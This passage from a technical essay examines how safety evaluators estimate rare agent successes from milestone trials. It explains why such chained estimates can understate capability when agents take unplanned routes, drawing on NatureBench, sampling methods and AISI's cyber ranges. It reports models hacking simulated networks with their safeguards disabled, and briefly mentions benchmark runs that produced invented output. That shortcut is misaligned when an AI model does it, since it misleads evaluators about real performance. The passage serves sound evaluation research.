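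|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,240 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 16,600 | 166 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1 in 242,000 | about 2,400 | 22% |
| 40 | 1 in 3.7 million | about 37,200 | 98% |

Doubling the number of failures nearly halves the limit on each of the four rates, so it divides their product by roughly 15. The developer can then permit about 15 times as many trials, which gives the agent about 15 times as many chances to succeed by the unlisted route. With forty failures at each milestone, the evaluator would certify a series of trials in which the agent almost certainly succeeds.

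A skipped milestone also has a large effect. If the agent can skip the third milestone, and doing so makes the last stage no easier, only thirty of the forty failures are relevant. The limit is then the product of three factors of 11.6% each, or about 1 in 650, so the record certifies six trials, down from 166.

### Two ways to use forty failures

An evaluator who can run forty short tests might consider forty full runs instead. Forty failed full runs put an upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate by any route. Ten failures at each of four milestones put an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 on the success rate by the listed route, about 1,460 times lower.

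Both calculations contain the figure 8.81%. If the four stages have the same success rate p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, the same as for forty full runs with success rate p. The stage calculation then multiplies four such rates together, and the three extra factors of 0.0881 make its result lower by a factor of 1,460. Both records consist of forty failures, so this difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

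One of those assumptions is the cap on the agent's chances after any history. Bishop and Povyakalo show how much the limit depends on it. They calculated limits for a safety system from tests of its separate parts, without assuming anything about how failures in different parts are related. If the system fails only when all its parts fail together, N failure-free tests spread over the parts give the same limit as N failure-free tests of the whole system. Passing a milestone corresponds to a part failing, because the agent must pass every milestone to complete the listed route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note this parallel and say that their much lower limit requires the cap.

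For example, suppose a hidden condition makes every stage easy in 8.8% of cases and impossible in the rest, and each stage trial is a new case. All forty trials would fail with a probability of about 2.5%, so the evaluator could not rule out such a condition. The agent would still complete the listed route in 8.8% of full runs. Without the cap, forty stage failures therefore prove no more about the listed route than forty failed full runs do.

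The limit on P(S) also depends on the single-path assumption, and dropping that assumption weakens the limit even more. If the agent might have any other route, the stage trials alone put no limit on P(S). The evaluator can get a weak limit by letting the ten first-stage trials continue to the end of the task, so that they become full runs. If all ten fail, the upper limit on the probability of success by any route is 31%.

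The comparison so far ignores the amount of computing used. If the four stages require equal amounts, forty full runs use up to four times as much computing as forty stage trials. With the computing used for the stage trials, the evaluator could make only ten full runs, which again give a limit of 31%.

Stage trials also show where an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested agents on long security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be poor at reusing what it had achieved earlier, but in most of the failed runs it never got far enough to have anything to reuse. The final success rate could not distinguish these two problems, and the paper recommends reporting both kinds of result. A developer who wants to know which skills a model lacks may learn more from forty stage trials than from forty full runs, even though only the full runs put a limit on what the model's overall success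 rate could be.

### Adding a term for the other routes

An evaluator can use the stage trials without the single-path assumption by adding a separate limit for everything outside the list. Let L be the limit for the listed route, and let δ be an upper limit on the probability that the agent succeeds in any other way. Since P(S) is the sum of P(C) and P(S without C),

P(S) ≤ L + δ

The single term δ must account for all the ways of leaving the list. L still depends on the transport assumption and the cap.

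With the forty failures and a δ of 1 in 10,000, the sum is 16 in 100,000. At that rate, the evaluator can certify 62 trials at the 1% target. Further stage trials reduce only L, so they cannot raise the number of certified trials above 100. To keep all 166 trials without more testing, the evaluator would have to show that δ is at most about 3 in 10 million, because L already accounts for almost all of the permitted risk.

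If L and δ each hold with 97.5% confidence, their sum holds with only 95%, since either limit could be wrong. To get 97.5% overall, the evaluator could calculate each limit at 98.75%, which would raise L from 6 to about 12 in 100,000.

Reporting L alone amounts to setting δ to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this mistake in estimates of catastrophic risk, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

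P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their illustration, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The added risk from a flawed argument matters mainly when the reported estimate is very small, as it is in a chained estimate with many stages.

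The same reasoning applies to a list of milestones. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that the list is complete, and thinks that if it isn't, the agent succeeds by another route once in 100 trials. If the missing route exists, there is an 81% chance that it works at least once in 166 trials. The overall chance is then 0.05 × 0.81, or about 4%, which is four times the target even without counting the listed route. This figure is a judgement rather than a confidence limit, and another evaluator might choose very different inputs. With the other inputs unchanged, an evaluator would have to be almost 99% sure that the list is complete to keep the missing route's contribution below 1%.

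Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw in an argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower. They reply that when an estimate is extremely low, nearly any other value would be higher. A missing route is a simpler case, because P(S without C) can't be negative, so including the route can't lower the estimate.

An evaluator can use full runs to bound δ, but would need about 36,900 of them without a success to show with 97.5% confidence that δ is at most 1 in 10,000. At the 100 million tokens per run that AISI allowed for "The Last Ones", that could take 3.7 trillion tokens. Those runs would also put the same bound on P(S), so the evaluator would no longer need the stage trials. Certifying 166 trials at the 1% target from full runs alone would take about 60,900 failures.

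A smaller number of full runs is still worthwhile, because one success by an unlisted route disproves the single-path assumption. Kaur similarly notes that a reproducible harmful output settles a question that no clean record can. But a hundred full runs have only a 1% chance of revealing a route that works once in 10,000 trials. Using the sum L + δ therefore saves work only if the evaluator has evidence besides failed runs that δ is small, such as a systematic search for other routes.

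## Experiments that compared the estimate with a known answer

An evaluator can test the milestone method on tasks that an agent completes fairly often, because ordinary full runs then measure the success rate directly. Højmark and colleagues did this in 2024 with ten short tasks and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment separates successes that followed the milestone list from those that did not.

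### Ten tasks with known success rates

The agents ran Python code, worked in a terminal and solved logic and arithmetic problems. The researchers adapted four of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In "marathon pace", for example, the agent has to work out how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon. In "scavenger hunt", it goes through folders of text files, each containing a puzzle that leads to the next file. In the simplest task, "double then double", it submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits each result. The researchers picked tasks in which each milestone builds on the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

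For each task, the researchers ran 100 full runs and 100 trials of each milestone, starting the trials of later milestones from states that the model had reached itself. They graded every full run in two ways. *Ordered-milestone grading* counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in the listed order, and the right final answer. This measures P(C), success by the listed route. *Outcome-based grading* counted only the final answer, which measures P(S), success by any route.

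| Task | Model | Milestones | Chained estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Success, ordered grading | Success, outcome-based grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
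| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The method worked well under ordered grading, which enforces the single-path assumption. Nine of the ten measured rates fell inside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Across the tasks, the chained estimate averaged 44% and the measured rate averaged 46%.

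The average success rate under outcome-based grading was 58%. The measured rate was higher than the chained estimate in all ten tasks and higher than the upper limit in seven of them.

The measured rates also have sampling error, since each comes from 100 runs. "Marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence" exceed their limits by less than two percentage points, and the standard error of those rates is about four points, so the true rates may well lie within the limits. "Secret Santa" is borderline. The other four clearly exceed their limits. For example, if the true rate in "agent script" were at the limit of 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 runs would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

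### Successes off the list

Both gradings use the same full runs, so the difference between them is the number of runs that reached the right answer without completing the list. These runs made up 121 of the 582 successes, or about one in five. "Scavenger hunt" and "freon volume" had 33 each, "food sales" had 22, and "double then double" had none.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to milestone lists covering only a narrow set of solutions. One of their four explanations is that agents can complete milestones in a different order, as in a crossword. This probably matters little for these ten tasks, because the researchers chose them for their fixed order.

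Another explanation is that a milestone may depend only weakly on the one before. One subtask, probably in "Secret Santa", had 12 possible answers. In the table, ten of the 62 "Secret Santa" runs that failed under ordered grading ended with the right answer. Blind guessing would produce about five of these, and the rest may have come from partial reasoning or from progress that the agent didn't submit.

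Agents also found approaches that the task designers had not foreseen. In one arithmetic problem, the designers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. It could then reach the right final answer without producing the intermediate value on the list of milestones.

The fourth explanation is that the grader missed progress. Some agents forgot to submit an intermediate result or used the wrong syntax. Models could also sometimes guess the output of a long program without running it, so they gave the answer without any visible work.

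An agent that does all the intermediate work but leaves out one submission has still followed the expert's route. The researchers did not publish how many of the 121 runs each explanation accounts for, and this can't be worked out from the totals. In "scavenger hunt", 46 of the 79 successes (58%) followed the list. If an agent solved every puzzle but made a mistake on each of five submissions 10% of the time, ordered grading would accept 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its successes. Such mistakes could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could agents looking through the folders and skipping some of the puzzles.

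For an inability argument, the estimate is too low in either case, because the agent does reach the goal. An evaluator can recover forgotten submissions by reading the transcripts of the stage trials, which would raise the pass rates, but would not learn from them how often another route leads to the goal.

### Start states that led nowhere

"Agent script" is the only task in which the estimate failed under both gradings. The agent has to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again depending on the output. GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 trials, and the researchers judged all seven programs to be poor. The second-stage trials started from these programs, and the estimate of 0.1% implies that only 1% or 2% of those trials succeeded.

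The researchers then repeated the second stage starting from an expert's program, and the estimate rose to 4.3%, which implies that more than half of the second-stage trials succeeded. Changing the start state made the estimate about 40 times higher, moving it from below both measured rates to above both.

The estimate for this task was 30 times lower than the outcome-based rate. Successes by unlisted routes explain a factor of three, because they raise the success rate from 1% to 3%. The remaining factor of ten is the gap between the estimate and the 1% success rate on the listed route, and the poor start states probably caused it. Chance may also have contributed, because the 1% comes from a single successful run. If the true rate on that route were only 0.3%, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 runs.

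The 100 second-stage trials also provide less information than 100 independent trials would, because they began from only seven different states. Suppose that one in seven first-stage successes leaves a program that the agent can build on. The chance that a set of seven contains no such program is (6/7)⁷, or 34%. An evaluator would then see almost no second-stage successes, even after a thousand more trials from the same seven programs. The confidence interval does not account for this risk because it was calculated as if the trials were independent.

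### How far the result carries

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 39% can be too low by a factor of 2.6 at most. Only tasks with low success rates can reveal large factors, and "agent script" is the only one here with a rate below 25%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about rates of 1 in 1,000 or less, where the same kind of omission can make an estimate too low by a much larger factor.

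The prompts for both the full runs and the stage trials instructed the agents to submit milestones, which may also have hidden some routes by steering the agents towards the list. The experiment didn't include a third set of runs with only the final goal in the prompt, which would have shown how much this mattered.

Højmark and colleagues expect milestone lists to capture a smaller share of the possible solutions as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, but their ten tasks are too short to test it.

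Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026. Højmark and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues still cited it for the underestimate in October 2026. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests current models as coding agents on 69 tasks in which they keep building on their own code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps and solved the whole task in 18.5% of its runs. A run counts as solved only if it gets full credit at every step, which is close to ordered-milestone grading, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would reach the final goal after missing a step.

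### Estimates that follow a single solution

Phuong and colleagues had two more methods for agents that fail even at single milestones. Both cover fewer routes than a milestone list does.

In *expert best-of-N*, the model proposes several possible next messages, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the ranking and picks the first message that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks message number i, the step counts as having a probability of

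1 / (i × (i + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate is the product over all the steps.

Even if every proposed message would have worked, the step contributes a factor of at most 1/2. GPT-3.5 completes "double then double" in 96% of runs, but eight steps at 1/2 each give 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate that Højmark and colleagues report. They tested the method with 16 proposals per step and three runs per task. The estimates averaged 3% over the ten tasks, against a measured success rate of 58%.

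They also argue that no conversion formula can correct these scores. Adding a step that asks the agent to print "hello world" at least halves the estimate but barely changes the success rate. With enough such steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one that the agent completes far less often.

The other method, *reference-solution likelihood*, multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of an expert's written solution. The result is a lower bound on the success rate, because it covers only one exact text. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the product is less than one in a billion, even if the model solves the task with different wording on almost every run.

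The same researchers proposed replacing expert best-of-N with the *Expert Completion Ratio*. The expert counts how many of the proposed messages make progress, uses that fraction as the step's success rate, and continues from the best message. On the ten tasks, these estimates averaged 41%, much closer to the measured 58%, but were still too low on eight of them.

The method assumes that a message the expert does not count as progress never leads to success. This is a poor assumption for an agent that can correct its mistakes. If 95% of messages make progress at each of 20 steps, the estimate is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but an agent that always recovers from a bad message would succeed nearly every time. The method also assumes that every message the expert counts as progress leaves the agent as likely to succeed as the best message would. This tends to raise the estimate, so the final figure can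 be either too low or too high.

### When the product is exact but the samples miss a route

The poor start states in "agent script" resemble a known problem in *subset simulation*, an engineering method that Højmark and colleagues compare to milestone estimates. Engineers describe a structure by random quantities, such as loads and material strengths, and give each combination a score that falls to zero when the structure fails. They draw perhaps 500 random cases and keep the 10% with the lowest scores. They then make small random changes to these to generate 500 new cases, accepting only cases that score no higher than the highest score among those they kept. They repeat the selection and generation until enough cases fail, then multiply the pass rates to estimate the probability of failure.

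In subset simulation, every failure must cross all the thresholds, so the product formula is exact. But *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives examples in which the method goes badly wrong. The journal version (Breitung, 2019) is subtitled "Counterexamples".

In one experiment, a structure depends on two independent quantities, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000 and the second about 2.9 in 10 million, so 99% of failures are of the first kind.

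Breitung chose the scores so that cases in the direction of the second kind of failure look more promising at first. A case with the second quantity at 2 is still far from failure but scores 0.3, while a case with the first quantity at 3.5 is close to failure but scores 0.5. Lower scores count as closer to failure, so the method selects the wrong cases. At the second selection, only about 1% of the probability below the threshold lies in the direction that produces 99% of the failures. With 500 cases per round, the method keeps an average of about 0.5 cases in that direction. Most runs keep none and never find the main kind of failure.

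Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran the method 100 times on this example. In 77 runs it missed the main failure region, and the estimates were far too low. The other 23 estimates tended to be too high, by a factor of about three on average. The mean of all 100 estimates was 2.4 in 100,000, not far from the true value of 3.2 in 100,000, but hardly any single estimate was close to the true value. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, made 10,000 runs. The mean of their estimates was almost exactly right, but most runs gave a much lower figure.

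In a single run, the surviving cases pass the thresholds at ordinary rates, and nothing in the output indicates that another region exists. Breitung therefore advised engineers to use subset simulation only if a different method can confirm the result.

### Two different errors

An unnecessary milestone makes the formula wrong, so more trials don't correct the estimate. In Breitung's example the formula is right, but the samples don't represent all the ways to fail, so taking more samples in each round brings the estimate closer to the true value.

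A milestone evaluation can have the second error even if every success must pass the listed milestones. Suppose an agent can pass the first milestone by approach A or approach B. It uses A in 95% of its passes, and then reaches the goal one time in 1,000. It uses B in the other 5%, and then reaches the goal half the time. The correct pass rate for the second stage is about 2.6%, nearly all of it from B.

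An evaluator who saves ten successful first-stage states will have none from approach B about 60% of the time. The measured second-stage rate will then be about 0.1%, 26 times too low. If one of the ten states comes from B, the measured rate will be about 5%, nearly twice the true rate. The average over many evaluations is correct, as in the subset simulation runs, but the most common result is a large underestimate.

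With an expert's prepared state, the estimate no longer depends on luck, but the same error recurs in every evaluation. If the expert used approach A, every evaluation will give about 0.1%, so averaging over a hundred evaluations won't reduce the error.

Losing a route is less serious if the remaining routes are equally good. Breitung also tried an example with four failure regions of equal probability. Only nine of 50 runs found all four, and he expected this might cause systematic underestimates. Kanjilal and Bect tested a nearly identical example with 10,000 runs and found no underestimate, because the surviving cases pass each later threshold at the same rate as the lost ones would have. The early pass rates already include all four regions, so the product still includes them. In the agent example, missing approach B would not cause an underestimate if both approaches led to the goal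 equally often.

### Keeping several routes alive

Engineers who use subset simulation have largely accepted the problem. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that results can depend on how the engineer writes the score, even when the conditions for failure stay the same. The team, which included Siu-Kui Au, one of the method's inventors, proposed a version that is less sensitive to the choice of score. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation for the reliability program OpenTURNS, mentions Breitung's examples as cases that can keep the method from reaching the true probability.

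The simplest remedy is to use more samples. With 500 samples per round, Kanjilal and Bect's subset simulation runs had a typical error of a factor of 78 on Breitung's first example. With 4,000 samples per round, the factor fell to about 5, but the runs took more than six times as much computation. An engineer who doesn't know that a second region exists also can't tell how many samples are enough.

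Kanjilal and Bect instead divide the possible cases into bins and select the lowest scores within each bin, so that one promising direction can't crowd out the others. With 500 cases per round and well-chosen bins, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3, with almost the same amount of computation as ordinary subset simulation. When one bin contained both the main failure region and half of the smaller one, the error was a factor of 76, which was hardly any improvement. The method also did slightly worse than ordinary subset simulation in the example with four equal regions, because it spread the same number of cases over more bins.

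Good bins therefore require some knowledge of the routes. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's algorithm finds the divisions itself. It takes pairs of cases and checks the score halfway between them. If the midpoint is further from failure than both cases, the two cases probably belong to separate regions, and the algorithm continues with an independent branch in each. It then adds the results of the branches, much as an evaluator can add the probabilities of routes that don't overlap. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) also divides the space, but fits an approximation of the score in each part. On Breitung's example, most of its runs at first underestimated the probability of failure, then returned to the overlooked region and corrected the estimate.

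These methods still need at least a few samples that lead towards each important region. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) discusses an example in which almost no random starting point leads towards an important region, because the score first rises on the way there. The paper's newer method runs one search at a time and rejects samples from areas that earlier searches covered, so later searches have to go elsewhere.

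An agent's state is a transcript and the contents of a computer, so two states have no midpoint. Methods that only need to save and copy runs are easier to transfer to agents. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes *multilevel splitting*, in which a run divides into independent copies when it first reaches a new level. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that a broad family of such methods gives the right answer on average. The proof also covers versions that make extra copies of runs in a channel with too few samples, provided the weights of the copies account for the extra copying.

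In the example with approaches A and B, suppose the evaluator has saved 40 first-stage states and two of them use approach B. If the evaluator picks states at random for 100 second-stage trials, only about five trials would start from B. The evaluator can instead run 50 trials for each approach and weight the success rates by 95% for A and 5% for B. The estimate is still right on average, and the success rate for B, which determines nearly the whole result, now comes from about ten times as many trials.

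Huber and Kim introduced *weighted ensembles* in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The method runs many simulations side by side, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular intervals, it sorts the simulations into bins. It copies simulations in bins that hold too few, dividing each one's weight among its copies, and merges simulations in bins that hold too many. A merge keeps one simulation at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives it the combined weight of the merged simulations. The estimate is the total weight that arrives at the goal.

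Copying and merging don't change the expected weight on any route, so the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins. For an agent's task, the bins could be the milestones. An agent that never found the administrator's password would stay in its bin and keep running, and its weight would still count if it got into the server some other way. The milestones would affect only how efficiently the evaluator uses computing power, and the single-path assumption would no longer be necessary. However, runs must continue after they fail to reach a milestone, so the method uses more computing power than stage trials.

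Højmark and colleagues called weighted ensembles a promising direction for agents but didn't test them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to estimate how often rare behaviours occur. Adaptive multilevel splitting produced fewer estimates of zero than other methods did. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently, which suits evaluators for whom a low estimate is the more dangerous mistake.

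None of the splitting methods can copy a run on a route until at least one run has entered it. If approach B appeared in only one of every 1,000 first-stage successes, an evaluator would need about 3,000 first-stage successes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

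## How often agents succeed by a route the experts did not plan

Evidence about the routes agents take has to come from tasks they complete fairly often, which are easier than the tasks that need milestone estimates. The most useful recent evidence comes from 900 runs on scientific problems, in which researchers classified the agents' methods, and from AISI's tests on simulated company networks.

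### Ninety scientific problems

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) turned 90 papers from Nature-family journals into tasks for coding agents. Each paper introduced a computational method and reported its score on a problem, such as identifying genes linked to cancer. The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method, and it can't search the web. It has four hours to match the published score by any method. It can submit repeatedly and sees its score each time.

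The researchers measure each result by its relative gap from the published one:

g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

The gap, g, is reversed in sign if lower results are better, and averaged across datasets if a task has several. A run matches the paper if g is at least 0. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the runs for shortcuts such as invented output, and runs that took a shortcut did not count as successes.

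Wang and colleagues compared the agent's method with the original paper's in 900 runs by ten agents. They sorted methods into broad families, such as statistical modelling, pretraining (training a model on a large body of general data first) and supervised prediction (training a model on labelled examples). Agents matched the paper's result in 37.7% of runs that used the same family of methods as the paper and 29.6% of runs that used a different one. Overall, they matched it in 32.2% of runs, or about 290.

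If every run belongs to one of these two groups, the three percentages imply that about 32% of the runs used the paper's family.

| Agent's method | Share of runs | Success rate | Successes per 100 runs of either kind | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the paper | 32% | 37.7% | 12.1 | 38% |
| Different family | 68% | 29.6% | 20.1 | 62% |

About three in five successes therefore used a different family of methods from the paper's. Runs that used the paper's family succeeded somewhat more often, but agents chose other families twice as often.

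Suppose an evaluator had taken a milestone list from each paper and let the agents work freely. Successes in a different family would not have followed the list, so P(C), the probability of success by the listed route, would be at most 12.1%. The end-to-end success rate P(S) was 32.2%, at least 2.7 times P(C).

The true factor is probably larger, because two methods in the same broad family can have quite different intermediate results. Wang and colleagues also classified the successful runs by the main reason they succeeded. They attributed only 9.0% to a method aligned with the paper's, 8.3% to an alternative that the agent reasoned out from the science, and the rest to general machine-learning engineering. In the largest group, 45.5% of successful runs, the agent recast the problem as supervised prediction. If only those 9.0% of runs followed the papers' milestones, the chained estimate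 would be 11 times too low.

Even a run with an aligned method can miss a milestone. In the cancer-gene task, the paper's method used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to analyse gene networks. Claude Opus 4.7 trained a different type of neural network on the same gene networks and beat the published result by 17.7%. The researchers present this run as an example of an aligned method, but it would fail a milestone that required a trained transformer and pass one that required any working model of the gene network.

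These tasks probably allow more routes to success than most dangerous tasks do. Any program that produces predictions gets a score, and many methods can reach a similar one. Only one main measure counts for each dataset, so an agent can match a paper's score without achieving everything the paper's method was meant to do. An agent that has to take over a particular server has a more specific goal, and perhaps fewer ways to reach it.

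### Agents that had to follow the paper

*NatureBench* also includes a steering experiment, although the researchers ran it to find defects in the tasks. They gave two models the original papers and told them to reproduce the methods faithfully. For this comparison, a result up to 5% worse than the published one counted as a success.

| Model | Successes when free to choose a method | Successes when told to follow the paper |
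|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 of 90 | 21 of 90 |

Both models succeeded about a quarter less often when they were given the expert's solution and told to use it. The researchers attribute this mainly to the heavier training and more complicated software that faithful reproduction required. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced no result on 29 tasks when it had to follow the paper, but on only one when it was free to choose its approach.

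For the 900 classified runs, the earlier formula for the error from steering, (1 − r) × (q − a), gives 0.68 × 8.1, which predicts that steering should add 5.5 percentage points. In the experiment, steering instead led to a drop of 12 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The likely explanation is that agents choose the paper's family of methods when it suits the problem and the time limit. They also need only a method of the same general kind, which may be much less demanding than the original. The success rate among agents that chose a route is therefore a poor guide to how agents would do if an evaluator assigned it to them. The typical success rate also varied by task, from 18% in biomedical modelling to 60% in relational reasoning, so the paper's family could look better just because agents chose it more often on easy tasks.

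The two reproductions together succeeded on 35 different tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 41 when it worked freely, so it solved at least six tasks that neither model had solved by following the paper. Some of these successes may be due to luck, but an evaluator who saw only the reproductions would have recorded none of them.

Milestone trials might have given higher figures than the full reproductions did. An agent that started a stage from an expert's prepared state would already have the trained model that it ran out of time to produce in the full reproduction. Multiplying the stage success rates could then give a high estimate for a route that the agent can hardly complete in four hours. The milestone list would also leave out the faster methods that agents actually use. The first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and the size of each depends on the time limit.

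### Software repairs

Coding benchmarks usually grade by outcome. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on real software projects, accepts any patch that passes its tests, whether or not it resembles the reference patch. To find out how often agents take another route, a researcher would have to compare the accepted patches with the reference patches. Classifying whole runs would be more informative, because two programmers can arrive at the same patch after different investigations.

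McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied what agents gain from further attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and four other benchmarks. After each submission, they invited the agent to improve its answer or try a substantially different approach. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. Telling the agent whether its answer was right mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

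These gains are consistent with agents behaving like the persistent one in the database example, which tries the shortcut after the expert's way fails. But they could also come from agents that corrected small mistakes and kept to their original approach. The scores don't distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to read the runs to find out which routes the agents took.

The same study also split a fixed total budget across several independent runs. This helped least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a code repository, possibly because an agent that continues after a failure keeps what it has learned and built, while a new run starts again. If so, an evaluation made up of many short runs would miss routes that an agent finds only late in a long run.

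### Two networks with a planned attack

AISI's simulated networks are closer to the tasks that developers worry about. They include "The Last Ones", which has a 32-step attack, and "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The planned attack on "Cooling Tower" has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI describes both networks as undefended, and the agent already has access when it starts.

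The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete "Cooling Tower". A newer version became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The newer version completed the 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, twice as often as it completed the seven-step attack, "Cooling Tower". If the steps within each attack were equally hard, and every successful attempt completed all of them, the pass rate per step would be 98.4% in "The Last Ones" and 84.2% in "Cooling Tower". The number of steps in an expert's plan is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

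AISI scores partial progress on "The Last Ones" as the share of the 32 steps that the agent completes. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the agent learns only whether it has completed the whole task. The scoring therefore leaves the agent free to depart from the planned route.

A full score would not prove that the agent followed the planned route. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reproduces an AISI chart in which the best attempts reach all 32 steps. Those attempts skipped nothing if the scorer checks every step separately, but if it credits a run with the furthest step reached, a run that bypassed ten steps would get the same full score. Calculating the share of successes that followed the plan therefore requires a record of which steps each successful run completed.

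With 32 steps, that share can fall quickly even if agents seldom leave the plan. Suppose a successful run has a 2% chance of skipping or replacing each step, independently of the others. The share of successes that pass every step is then

0.98³² ≈ 52%

and the chained estimate is about half the true success rate. At 10% per step, only 3.4% of successes would follow the whole plan, and the estimate would be 29 times too low. An evaluator who watched one such agent would see it follow the plan at nine steps out of ten and might well conclude that the plan described it accurately.

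Fewer and broader milestones would reduce this error. AISI's chart also groups the 32 steps under nine milestones, the last of which is control of the full network. An agent that replaces a step but rejoins the plan before the next milestone can still pass all nine. If agents rejoin in time after four out of five departures, a 2% chance of leaving the plan at each step becomes a 0.4% chance per step of missing a milestone, and 88% of successful runs pass all nine. The evaluator loses little statistical precision, because most of the gain in precision comes from the first few divisions of a task. But each trial takes longer, and a weak agent may never pass a broad milestone.

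### A network without a planted route

AISI built a third network, "Zero Energy", with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the agents received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

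AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 73% with 97.5% confidence.

AISI planted no route, so there was no reference solution to take milestones from. It says the models found attack paths it had not intentionally placed. They formed hypotheses, tested them in experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. A milestone list written before the test could have covered a technique that an agent worked out during it only in very general terms.

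*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, on how soon the network fell: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The designers had spent months closing off routes, so they were well placed to list the ones that remained. An evaluator with less time and only one reference solution would probably do worse.

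Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking, as a test of inability requires.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A route that a team would notice and block counted as a success.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.
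- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this leaves an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

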